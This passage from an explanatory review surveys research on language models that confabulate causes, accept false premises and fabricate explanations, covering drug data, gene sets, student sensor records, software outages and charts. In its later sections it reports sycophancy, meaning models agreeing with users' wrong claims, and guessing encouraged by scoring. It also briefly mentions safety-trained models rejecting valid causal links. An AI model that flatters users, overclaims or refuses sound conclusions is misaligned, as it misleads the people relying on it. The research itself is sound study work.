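| Did not take the drug | 15 | 5 | 15/20 = 75% |

The contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"), is the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it:

ΔP = 30/40 − 15/20 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0

Patients recovered equally often with and without the drug, so the records give no evidence that it works. They don't prove that it is useless, because with only 60 patients, equal rates could occur by chance even if the drug raised the recovery rate by 20 percentage points.

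People often conclude that such a drug works. Helena Matute and colleagues, who reviewed this research in 2015, call the error an illusion of causality and sum up the reasoning behind it as "I take the pill. I happen to feel better. Therefore, it works." The illusion tends to be stronger when most patients recover and most of them took the drug, as in the table above. The 30 patients who took the drug and recovered are the largest group and are easy to remember. But judging whether the drug works also requires the recovery rate of the patients who did not take it.

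Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted the task for language models. They wrote 1,000 sets of records with a contingency of zero and gave each one to three models as a list. The treatments' average rating out of 100 was 75.2 from GPT-4o mini, 43.5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.8 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini gave the correct answer of zero in 28.5% of cases, Claude in 12.1% and GPT-4o mini in none.

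Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran each set ten times in a follow-up with the same main title and found similar averages of 75.7, 40.5 and 33.1. The follow-up used the same three models, and its averages for single runs at default settings match those from 2024. It therefore shows that the ratings were stable but is not an independent replication.

The models rated invented or unnamed treatments slightly higher, if anything, than real ones such as paracetamol for fever. Prior knowledge could justify rating paracetamol above zero, whatever the records showed, but not a treatment that was invented or unnamed.

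Other features of the test could have raised the ratings. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not count the patients in writing. The scale described 50 as "quite effective" and had no option for saying that the records were inconclusive. Carro and colleagues accept that models may avoid the ends of a scale and so rarely answer zero. They also suggest that ratings might be higher if a list began with patients who took the drug and recovered. Their printed example begins with thirteen such patients.

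Another weakness of the drug experiment is that none of the treatments worked, so a model that rated everything zero would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would have rated an effective drug higher than a useless one. The number-series experiment guards against this problem by including real patterns. The problem matters because, as *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports, models with safety training often reject valid causal links.

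### Comparing models with people

The drug experiment had no human participants, and Carro and colleagues say that earlier studies of people differ too much in method for a fair comparison. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models on a related task. The researchers presented statements about the behaviour of two animal communities and asked them to choose a teammate from one of the two. For the larger community, 18 statements described good behaviour and 8 described bad behaviour. For the smaller one, the numbers were 9 and 4, so the share of good behaviour was 69% in both.

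People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Nine models chose it 15% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2, the newest of them, chose it 12% of the time. People and the models differed much less in a similar task about investing in one of two companies. People chose the smaller company 40% of the time and the models 31%, while GPT-5.2 chose it slightly more often than people did, at 43%.

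Mai and colleagues interpret a strong preference for the larger group as a sign that the models associated that group with good behaviour. But the choice was forced, and 26 statements are a more reliable guide than 13, so a cautious person might pick the larger community without believing that its members behaved better.

The researchers also ran a version in which the larger community had a slightly worse record, with 16 good statements out of 24 (67%) against 9 out of 13 (69%). Four models still chose the smaller community only 22% to 35% of the time. This is evidence against the innocent explanation, but it isn't decisive, because caution could outweigh a difference of two or three percentage points. When the two communities had equal numbers of statements but clearly different records, all four models usually chose the better one.

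Telling the models to reason step by step narrowed their average gap with people in the animal task from 31 to 20 percentage points. This is some evidence that requiring number-only replies in the drug experiment made the models perform worse than they would in ordinary use, where they can write out their working.

### Random sets of genes

Biologists often finish an experiment with a list of genes that became more active together and want to know what the genes have in common. If most of them help to repair DNA, for example, that suggests a mechanism behind the change. The usual method is enrichment analysis, which compares the list with databases of genes whose functions are known and tests whether the overlap is greater than expected by chance.

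In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) gave five models lists of genes and asked them to name each list's shared function from what they had learned in training. Some lists came from the Gene Ontology, a database in which experts group genes by function. Others contained genes that the researchers had picked at random. In the full prompt, which they printed in their 2024 preprint, the researchers asked for the most prominent biological process and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If there was no such process, they told the model to answer "System of unrelated proteins" and give a score of 0.

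GPT-4 declined to name a function for 87% of the random lists but named one with medium or high confidence for 96% of the real lists, so general caution doesn't explain the result. Enrichment analysis, the standard method, found nothing significant in 73% of the random lists. GPT-4 therefore reported a function where there was none about half as often (13% against 27%).

The other four models, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70b, were also allowed to decline, but they were falsely confident about random lists. GPT-3.5 named real lists about as close to the experts' names as GPT-4 did, yet it didn't notice when a list had no shared function. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same weakness with numbers. It was right about every exact series but wrong about most of the random ones, even when it could call them random.

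A biologist might find few false statements in a model's account of a random list of genes. Most genes do several things, so a writer can often find a theme that involves many of the genes on a list and describe each gene accurately in relation to it. Hu and colleagues had four scientists check 403 sentences that GPT-4 wrote about 20 gene lists from real experiments. The scientists confirmed 354 (88%).

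Of the other 49 sentences, 34 were speculation about what a gene does. In one account whose theme was transport inside cells, GPT-4 wrote that the gene REN "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes", which would help REN fit the theme. The reviewers could not verify this. Even if every sentence about the genes were true, that would not show that the genes had changed together because of a shared function.

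GPT-4 also did not name a function for 165 of 300 gene lists from real experiments, while enrichment analysis left only 71 unnamed. Unlike the random lists, these lists have no known right answer, so nobody can say how often GPT-4 was right not to name one. But many of the names from enrichment analysis matched only a small part of the list.

A later system, *GeneAgent* (2025), has a model check its own claims against expert databases. The NIH, the American medical research agency, developed it and first tested it on 1,106 gene sets with known functions. This test can measure how often GeneAgent finds the right function, but not how often it would invent one for a random set.

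### Newer models

The models in the number-series, drug and gene experiments date from 2023 to 2025. There seems to be no published repeat of any of the three on the leading models of late 2026, so nobody knows how often those models would fail. There are reasons to expect them to do better. In the number-series experiment, models that reasoned before answering did much better under the original request than those that did not. A model that can run code can also compute two recovery rates in a couple of lines. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about genes where the correct choice is "no right answer". It found that newer and larger models tended to choose this more often, though the improvement was uneven and depended on what the question was about.

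Other experiments from 2026 show that AI analysts still report effects in data that contain none. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes a test in which agents looked for variables that help forecast investment returns. In 110 simulated samples, no such variable existed. The three commercial agents, Opus, Sol and Terra, reported finding one in 34%, 16% and 44% of these samples, and the open model Qwen3-32B did so in 35%. A conventional statistical test gave a false positive in 8%. Each agent's rate was similar in a second batch of 80 samples with no real effect.

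Gunsilius and colleagues asked their agents for a compelling finding, but the forecasting experiment used neutral instructions, so pressure from the user does not explain its results. Those instructions did not specify how strong the evidence had to be, however, so the agents may have applied a looser standard than the conventional 5% rather than misread their own calculations. These rates are also not comparable with the 73% of wrong answers on random number series, because the tasks are so different.

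*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a test in which agents analyzed real datasets that had been altered to remove any effect. The agents answered a question about each dataset on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For a dataset on extramarital affairs, the agent answered 80. It said that people with children were less likely to have an affair and that it had taken statistical significance into account.

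## Giving a real pattern an unsupported cause

A model that describes a real pattern correctly and then adds an unsupported cause is harder to catch than one that finds a rule in random numbers. Anyone who knows where the numbers came from can show that the rule is spurious. But suppose a phone records that a student was much less active than usual on Tuesday, and a model attributes this to stress. The record contains no evidence of stress, and it could look the same if the student had been ill or had left the phone at home.

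*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term epistemic overreach for explanations that imply more than the available evidence can justify. As with confabulation, such an explanation can still be true, since the student may have been stressed. A reply can also be false without overreaching. For example, "the phone recorded little activity, so the student was probably less active than usual" is a reasonable reading of the record, but it could be wrong if the phone's sensor had failed.

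A confabulated mechanism is one kind of overreach. Other kinds include a diagnosis the data do not support and a tone of certainty about weak evidence. Researchers only need to compare an explanation with the evidence the model received to measure overreach, so they can study real events whose causes nobody knows.

### Headlines from correlations

The group behind the drug experiment also ran an early test of this error. For *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues took 100 research abstracts about correlations from a website that collects absurd coincidences. They asked three models to act as journalists and write a headline for each. Three of the researchers then sorted the headlines by whether they claimed a cause.

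GPT-4o mini presented the correlation as causal in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. One example was "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power". Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this least often, at a rate close to the 22% that an earlier study found in human-written press releases. When the prompt implied that the journalist already believed in a causal link, all three models wrote more causal headlines, with the largest increase, 17%, for GPT-4o mini.

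The experiment shows that these models would write causal headlines from evidence that was only correlational. It is a poor guide to how often a current model would claim causation when explaining a sales chart, because the models tested are now two years old, headlines leave little room for caution, and a correlation between an internet meme and wind power lends itself to a pun.

### Unusual days in students' lives

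Zhu and colleagues asked three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano, what might have contributed to each of 829 unusual days in the lives of American college students. On each day, a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. The days came from three datasets, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, which combine measurements from phones and other devices with students' own reports of their mood.

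Each model received data on the unusual day and the two days before it, at three levels of evidence. The first level included only activity, sleep and mood. The second added signs of social contact and phone use, such as conversations or calls. The third added context, such as deadlines in StudentLife, or location and the university calendar in the other two collections.

The researchers also used two prompts. In the open prompt, they asked for an explanation and included mild reminders, such as to avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. In the bounded prompt, they told the model to use only the listed evidence, propose only causes it could trace to the data, and acknowledge missing data. Using three models, three levels of evidence and two prompts for each of the 829 days, they generated 14,922 explanations.

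Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded every explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions. Three were about whether the explanation named a cause that the evidence did not support, treated an association as a cause, or introduced a mechanism that nobody could observe in the data. The others covered missing data, confidence, the order of events, and diagnoses. The overreach score is the share of the 16 questions answered "yes".

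| Dataset | Mean score, open prompt | Mean score, bounded prompt | Share of causal questions answered "yes", open prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.168 | 0.098 | 0.394 |
| GLOBEM | 0.139 | 0.083 | 0.295 |
| CollegeExperience | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.325 |

A score of 0.168 means that explanations overreached in an average of 2.7 of the 16 ways. The scores would be higher without the four questions about the order of events, which the models almost never got wrong. Unsupported causes were the most common problem in all three collections, followed by overconfidence. Typically, a model described the unusual day correctly and then gave an unsupported reason for it.

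One StudentLife participant's mood score fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. GPT-5 nano correctly described the low mood, then suggested possible causes. Its reply scored 0.438, or seven of the 16 questions, for faults that included an unsupported cause and a speculative mechanism.

In a case from GLOBEM, a supposed night of poor sleep was recorded as lasting 25.67 hours. That is longer than a day, so the measurement was the first thing to question. GPT-5 nano called the value unusual for that student and then suggested possible explanations for it.

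Many of the other days may have needed no explanation either. If a student's daily activity follows a normal distribution and nothing changes, about 16% of days, or roughly one a week, will still be at least one standard deviation below average. The Region 14 problem therefore applies here too, but none of the 16 questions covered whether an explanation took ordinary variation into account.

### More evidence and more careful wording

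Giving models more evidence did not always reduce speculation. In StudentLife, the average score under the open prompt hardly changed across the three levels of evidence (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168). The average fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but Llama accounted for much of the improvement. GPT-5 nano's score was slightly higher with the most evidence than with the least in all three collections.

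Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when data are detailed enough to suggest an explanation but not to establish a cause. A model can connect a bad night on Wednesday with a deadline on Friday, but the data don't show that the student was worried about the deadline. They point out that StudentLife, which had the most detailed information about students' academic lives, also had the highest score.

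The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. At the first level, which had no deadlines, the three collections scored almost the same. StudentLife ended up highest because its score stayed about the same while the others fell, so adding deadlines did not make overreach more common on average. The deadlines may have prevented the improvement seen in the other two collections, but the collections differ in too many ways to be sure.

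The bounded prompt helped more than extra evidence, reducing the average score by 37% to 42%. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-5 nano's score fell by about 60% in each collection, while Qwen's fell by only 6% in CollegeExperience. Llama's score rose in a few conditions where it had started very low.

The bounded prompt also told models to use phrases such as "may suggest" when the evidence was weak. Zhu and colleagues warn that such phrases do not make an explanation grounded. "The data may suggest stress" still implies that the data are evidence of stress, even though it sounds cautious. If illness or a forgotten phone would explain the data at least as well, the sentence claims too much. "It may be worth asking whether the student was stressed" makes no such claim about the data.

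It is unclear how well the grading separated these two kinds of sentence. The prompts asked what *may* have contributed to the day, and the judge could mark down any factor that the evidence did not support. Some of the measured overreach may therefore be guesses that the models presented as guesses. But the open prompt included some advice to be cautious, so a person who simply asks "why did I sleep badly?" might get a worse answer than these models gave.

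Two of the researchers checked the grading scheme by scoring 100 explanations themselves. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all. Their scores differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the average difference between the open and bounded prompts. If errors of this size are random, they can largely cancel out over thousands of explanations. But the check compared the two researchers only with each other, so it would not reveal a consistent bias in Claude's grading. The results also come from three small models, and larger ones might do better or worse.

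### Finding the cause of a software outage

Nobody knows why those students had bad days, so the study could not test whether any explanation was correct. Software outages allow such a test, because engineers can introduce a fault on purpose and ask a model to find it. A modern web service consists of many small programs, or microservices, that call one another. A fault in one can cause errors in several others, and engineers then search logs and measurements for the source, a process known as root-cause analysis.

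*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 90 such faults from eight public datasets. Three mid-priced models named the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases, depending on how they accessed the data. The best result, from GPT-6.1 Sol with the coding agent Codex, was 88.9%. The best conventional statistical method was right 38.9% of the time, and a random choice would have been right 5.5% of the time.

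In one of these faults, an online shop's shopping-cart program could no longer reach the inventory program. The cart's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, while the inventory program produced no errors because it was no longer receiving requests. Two agents with partly fixed procedures wrongly blamed the cart. One of them never read the logs, which contained hundreds of records of the cart's connections to inventory being refused.

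An agent that used the same model and was free to choose its own steps found those log entries. It then checked how many requests inventory was receiving and found that the rate had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none. Both accounts started from a true observation about the cart, but only the second agent tested where the errors came from.

Bi and colleagues scored only the name of the component. An engineer also needs to know how the fault spread, which is the mechanism. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored both in 5,000 runs on 500 deliberately introduced faults. For each fault, they worked out the true path from the faulty program to the visible problem and compared it with the path the agent reported.

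They measured the match with a quantity called Edge F1. If E is the set of links the agent reported and E* is the set of true links, then

Edge F1 = 2|E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

where the vertical bars mean the number of links in a set. An agent that reports three links, two of them correct, when the true path also has three, scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or about 0.67.

The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right program in 90.0% of cases, but its average Edge F1 for the links in those cases was only 0.67. With a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, the same agent named the right program in 79.2% of cases, and its average Edge F1 in those cases was 0.66. The stronger model was therefore much better at finding the cause but hardly any better at describing the mechanism once it had found it.

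Lu and colleagues also read the 154 runs in which this agent, with either model, named the wrong program. In 54.0% of Claude's failures and 68.3% of Qwen's, the agent claimed that a fault passed from one program to another without testing that link in the data. These figures don't show how often it did this in successful runs. Every agent had to report a path at the end, so some of the wrong links may have been guesses to complete the answer.

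Other tests have found the same gap between naming a cause and explaining its mechanism. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for 11 leading models on 500 faults. The models named at least one faulty program in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the visible problem by a verified path in only 61.5%. About a fifth of these partly or wholly correct answers therefore lacked a sound account of how the fault had spread. The models named exactly the right set of faulty programs in 20.7% of cases.

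*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) looks at what a model had read before it answered. On two systems, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without collecting all the required evidence in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, collected all the required evidence but still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% and 18.1% of cases.

These models are far better than chance at finding causes, but the tests make the task easier. Bi and colleagues excluded faults that had left no detectable evidence in the data, and a model that gave no answer scored zero. Both choices are reasonable for comparing diagnostic methods, but they meant that a model could never score points for recognising that the data were insufficient, which was often the right response to the students' records.

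In real systems, the data sometimes contain no sign of the cause. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) tries to separate these cases from failures of reasoning by giving a model the correct answer and asking it to reconstruct the reasoning that leads there. The paper warns that this method undercounts the cases with insufficient data, because a model that knows the answer can construct a path to it that the evidence alone would not have singled out.

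### When the best explanation is good enough

A defender of the models could object that this standard is too strict, because people often infer causes they did not observe. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of reasoning abduction. In 1965, Gilbert Harman popularised a closely related idea, inference to the best explanation, which means comparing several explanations and accepting the one that would best explain the evidence.

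Applied to the student, the argument runs:

1. The student was much less active than usual on Tuesday.
2. Stress would explain this better than any other available explanation.
3. Therefore, the student was probably stressed.

People judge which explanation is best partly by its simplicity, how much it explains and how well it fits what they already know. This is a serious objection to how Zhu and colleagues measured overreach, because they told the judge not to use common sense or outside knowledge in an explanation's favour. One student in their data slept for nearly 14 hours and barely moved. A doctor might reasonably suspect illness, but the judge was supposed to treat an unsupported suggestion of illness as overreach.

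The best-known reply to the argument is in Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He pointed out that we can only choose among the explanations we have thought of, and the best of these may be "the best of a bad lot". Suppose a model considers stress, illness and a late night, with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%. Stress is the best of the three, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong. To conclude that the best explanation is probably true, one needs a reason to think that the true explanation is on the list.

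Peter Lipton argued in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) that scientists often have reason to think the truth is among the theories they are considering. To rank theories reliably, they need background knowledge that is mostly true. They acquired that knowledge by choosing among earlier theories, so the truth must have been among those theories fairly often. Lipton also noted that comparing a theory with its own negation makes the list complete. Other defenders of inference to the best explanation add that the best explanation must be good in its own right, so sometimes the correct conclusion is that none of the candidates is good enough.

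This answer works well for software outages. Bi and colleagues gave each agent a list of components that always included the faulty one, and the agents could test a candidate by looking for evidence that would exist only if it were the cause. But nobody has a complete list of reasons why a student might have a quiet day, and the most important possibility left out is often that nothing in particular happened.

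The size of the problem is easiest to see with probabilities. Floridi and colleagues note that some philosophers regard inference to the best explanation as an informal version of Bayes' theorem:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

Here h is the explanation and e is the evidence. The left side is the probability of the explanation given the evidence. It is proportional to the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, multiplied by the probability of the explanation before anyone saw the evidence.

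Suppose a student is stressed on 100 days out of 1,000. Activity is low on 25 of those days and on 135 of the other 900, for a total of 160 low-activity days. The student is stressed on about 16% of the low-activity days, compared with 10% of all days, so low activity is weak evidence of stress. But if stressful days are otherwise like the rest, activity would have been low on 15 of them without the stress, so stress accounts for only about 10 of the 160 low-activity days. A model that attributed all 160 to stress would be wrong about the other 150, even if stress were the best single explanation it could offer.

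More detail can make this worse by making an explanation more convincing without making it more likely to be true. Lipton distinguished the "loveliest" explanation, which would provide the most understanding if it were true, from the "likeliest". "The student was stressed about Friday's deadline" explains more than "the student was stressed", but it can't be more probable, because it is true only if the student was stressed and the deadline was the reason. The extra context in StudentLife could have this effect.

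Floridi and colleagues argue that language models can propose explanations but do not test them against reality unless they are connected to other systems. That describes a model that has to answer from a student's record alone. The agent that found the inventory fault was connected to such a system. It suspected inventory after reading the cart's errors, then looked up request counts that could have shown it was wrong.

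## Explaining a trend that the question invents

Suppose sales rose all year, but a manager who has misread the chart asks a model why they fell. This is a loaded question because it assumes a fall that didn't happen, so any direct answer will be wrong, however sensible the cause it offers. Unlike the errors in the previous sections, which began with the model, this one begins with a false pattern supplied by the user, and the model only has to add a cause.

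*AbstentionBench* (2025) lists false premises as one of six situations in which a model should abstain, or decline to answer the question as asked. A model that can see the chart can do better by telling the manager that sales rose.

Cautious wording does not correct a false premise. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. A poor reply mentions "various theories" and calls the science complex and still debated. The user could conclude that vaccines might cause autism, even though the reply never states that they do. A good reply says that scientists reject the link and that the original study was retracted for fraud.

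### Charts that contradict the question

In *CHARTHAL*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on questions about charts from scientific papers. o4-mini wrote the questions and reference answers, then people discarded the bad ones and corrected the rest. Of the 1,062 questions, 210 began with a statement that the chart contradicted.

Of the 210 questions that contained a false statement, 80 then asked for an explanation, a cause, an interpretation or a prediction. One such question might be "Sales fell steadily from January to June. What could explain the decline?" The other 130 asked for a fact or a simple calculation.

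Wang and colleagues report scores for all 210 questions together, not separately for the 80 that request explanations. GPT-5 passed 35 of the 210 (16.67%), so it passed at most 44% of the 80.

| Model | Score on ordinary questions | Score on all 210 contradicted questions | Highest possible score on the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 49.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.6% | 19.0% | 50% |
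| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 16.7% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9% | 9.0% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 67.4% | 1.9% | 5% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 41.8% | 0% | 0% |

Five other models also scored zero on the contradicted questions. GPT-5 mini had the best score on ordinary questions, so an inability to read charts does not explain its poor result. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5's score on the contradicted questions to only 19.5%.

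Some of the failures, however, were not invented explanations, because a reply had to point out the contradiction to pass. If the question was "Sales fell all year. What were they in June?", a model that gave the right figure for June without mentioning the false statement scored zero. On the 80 requests for explanations, a reply also failed if it sounded overconfident, even if it had corrected the premise.

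The grading of the 80 could also have erred in the other direction. The grader, GPT-4o, had only the question, the reply and the information that the question contained a false statement. Without the chart, it could not check whether the reply had corrected the right thing. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Charts that are wrong

Sometimes the manager reads the chart correctly but the chart is wrong, which can happen when a model draws it. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,482 tasks that required them to find figures in long documents, calculate the values to plot and write code to draw the chart. The documents were scientific papers, company filings and reports on start-up companies.

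The researchers scored the three steps separately. They scored the figures and the calculated values with F1, the measure described above for the paths of software faults, applied here to numbers instead of links. To score the finished chart, they used a model to answer yes-or-no questions about the image and calculated the share of questions the chart passed.

On the start-up reports, which averaged 218 pages, the charts scored 0.45 on average, but the data behind them scored only 0.15 for figures taken from the report and 0.28 for calculated values. Gemini 3 Pro's charts scored 0.74, but its calculated values scored 0.45. On the scientific papers, models given only the data they needed found most of the figures (0.69) but often miscalculated (0.24).

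These scores don't measure how often a chart had a false trend. Leaving out a number or adding an unnecessary one lowers F1, even if every plotted value is right. Only two or three of the roughly thirteen questions about each chart's image covered trends and the order of values, so a chart could fail all of these and still score about 0.8. Tang and colleagues do not report how many charts showed a rise as a fall.

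If a manager asks why sales fell and the chart wrongly shows a fall, a model that compares the two will find no conflict. It would need the original figures to find the mistake.

### A made-up figure that completes the problem

Models often notice when they lack information, but they are much less likely to object when a question supplies it, even if nothing else supports it. Madiraju (2026) showed this in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* by adding invented facts to school mathematics problems.

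One problem did not state the price of the things Jones sells. When the question began with an invented fact that could not be used in a calculation, "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", and asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that it could not answer because the problem contained no financial information. When the question began with an invented price, "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

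Madiraju repeated this comparison with four models, using 150 problems for each version. When the invented fact was usable, objections that the question could not be answered were 8 to 30 percentage points less common, and answers were 9 to 37 points more common. For the largest model, Gemma-4-26B, objections fell from 91% to 79% of replies when the fact concerned a person in the problem. The gap was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it appeared in all four.

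This is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem. The question included the words "given that", and nobody told the models to reject facts that appeared only in the question. A person who accepted both statements would behave the same way, since Jones's birthplace has no bearing on prices. Madiraju accepts that $42 is a reasonable answer if we assume the price is $3. Some replies in a related test are harder to excuse. Each question in that test came with a passage, and some models wrote that "the passage states" a figure that appeared only in the question.

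A further test used values that were wrong, not just unsupported. Madiraju changed or deleted one intermediate result in a worked solution and had a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, continue from there. The model still reached the right answer 98% of the time after a late result was deleted, but only 35% of the time after the result was changed, although it could have checked the value against the problem.

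A question that says sales fell also gives a model something to work with, because the model can suggest causes for a fall as soon as someone mentions one. If it treats false trends as these models treated invented prices, a model with no sales data will object to "why did sales change?" but answer "why did sales fall?". This is a conjecture, because Madiraju did not test questions about trends.

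### Differences between models

Models differ in how often they go along with a false premise. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which developers can build into their apps. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, such as requests for a property of something that does not exist. It answered 69.1% of them with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The rates for three other small models were 26.4% for Gemma-3-4B, 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.3% for Ministral-3B.

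Part of the gap could come from how the models report confidence. Apple's model nearly always reports about 99% confidence, so almost any answer it gives counts as confident. This does not explain the difference from Gemma, though, because the two models differed mainly on questions with false premises. On ordinary factual questions, they gave confident wrong answers at almost the same rate (67.9% and 66.0%).

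Apple's model ran on a laptop in a mode that restricts the format of its answers, while the others ran on servers. Pandey and colleagues warn that these differences may have affected the comparison. The questions tested facts rather than trends, so the 69.1% does not estimate how often the model would explain a fall in sales that never happened.

### Why models go along

The simplest explanation is that the model does not notice that the premise is false. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this with questions people had asked on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in this collection have a false premise. The test used 500 of these and 500 with sound premises.

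The five models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling false-premise questions from sound ones. A classifier based on confidence ranked a false-premise question as more suspect than a sound one between 50% (chance) and 58% of the time, depending on the model. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84.

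Those questions required general knowledge, whereas a chart shows the model the evidence that contradicts the question. The model could still misread the chart or never look at it. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes another explanation, that models answer a different question from the one the user asked. A model might treat "Why did sales fall?" as "Why do sales fall?", which has many good answers that don't depend on the chart. Both explanations would be hard to maintain if a model correctly said that this chart showed a rise and then explained a fall in it anyway.

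### Rewards for answering

Training may also teach models to answer when they should not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

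They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average. "I don't know" still scores zero and is now the better choice.

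The arithmetic shows what the tests reward, but not whether this is why models behave as they do. Training experiments show that rewards can change whether a model answers or abstains. *KARL* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was rewarded only for right answers, its accuracy improved but it stopped abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward for "I don't know" reduced Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model then abstained on 41% of questions, including some it would otherwise have got right. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question.

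On open-ended questions, which are more like "why did sales fall?", the reward did not reduce wrong answers. The models almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were too few such answers to reward. Changing the scoring may therefore not be enough to change the behaviour, though this result does not refute the incentive account.

Loaded questions also fit the argument imperfectly. If sales rose, "sales rose" is a correct answer, not an abstention, and a test could give it full marks. Models would learn to accept premises only if nearly all their training questions had true premises, so that challenging one was rarely rewarded. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss single factual questions, such as someone's birthday.

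Human ratings might have a similar effect on longer answers. The 2025 review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on those ratings learn to answer confidently and fluently.

Researchers could test the incentive account directly by training two copies of a model, one with rewards for correcting false premises and one without. If both explained imaginary trends equally often, that would count against the account. The account also does not explain why Apple's model went along with false premises nearly ten times as often as Ministral, unless their training rewarded different things.

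### Agreement with the user

Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, even when that person is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the first systematic study of it. They traced part of the behaviour to human ratings that rewarded agreement over correctness.

In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, although the user gave no reasons. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced in the subject made almost no difference. This suggests that the models were not simply treating the opinion as evidence, because an advanced user's opinion should then have counted for more.

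In some cases, a model could still be agreeing with the user because it does not know the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore counted only questions that models had shown they could answer. Pushback without an argument changed 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to these questions, 10.7% of Mistral-7B's and 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's.

Models can also invent reasons when they agree with a user. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined 1,462 sentences that tipped a small reasoning model towards a user's wrong answer. Another model classified 41% of these sentences as plausible but incorrect reasoning, and a further 22% as cases where the reasoning model treated the user's suggestion as a constraint on the answer rather than a hypothesis to test. A model that treated "sales fell" as a constraint would look for a cause without checking whether sales had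 fallen.

But the users in these experiments stated an opinion or challenged an answer, whereas someone who asks why sales fell may have no view to defend. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) classes accepting a flawed premise as a subtle form of sycophancy, but this definition does not show that accepting a premise and agreeing with an opinion have the same cause. There is good evidence that models learn to agree with users, but much less evidence that this is why they explain imaginary trends.

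Researchers could test whether models explain invented trends mainly to agree with the user by changing who makes the false claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes this design for multiple-choice questions, with the same wrong answer coming from the user, a third party, an expert or a reference work. For a chart, the false claim that sales fell could come from the manager asking the question or from an automatic caption. If models explained the fall equally often in both cases, agreement with the user could not be the main cause.

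### Taking the premise for granted

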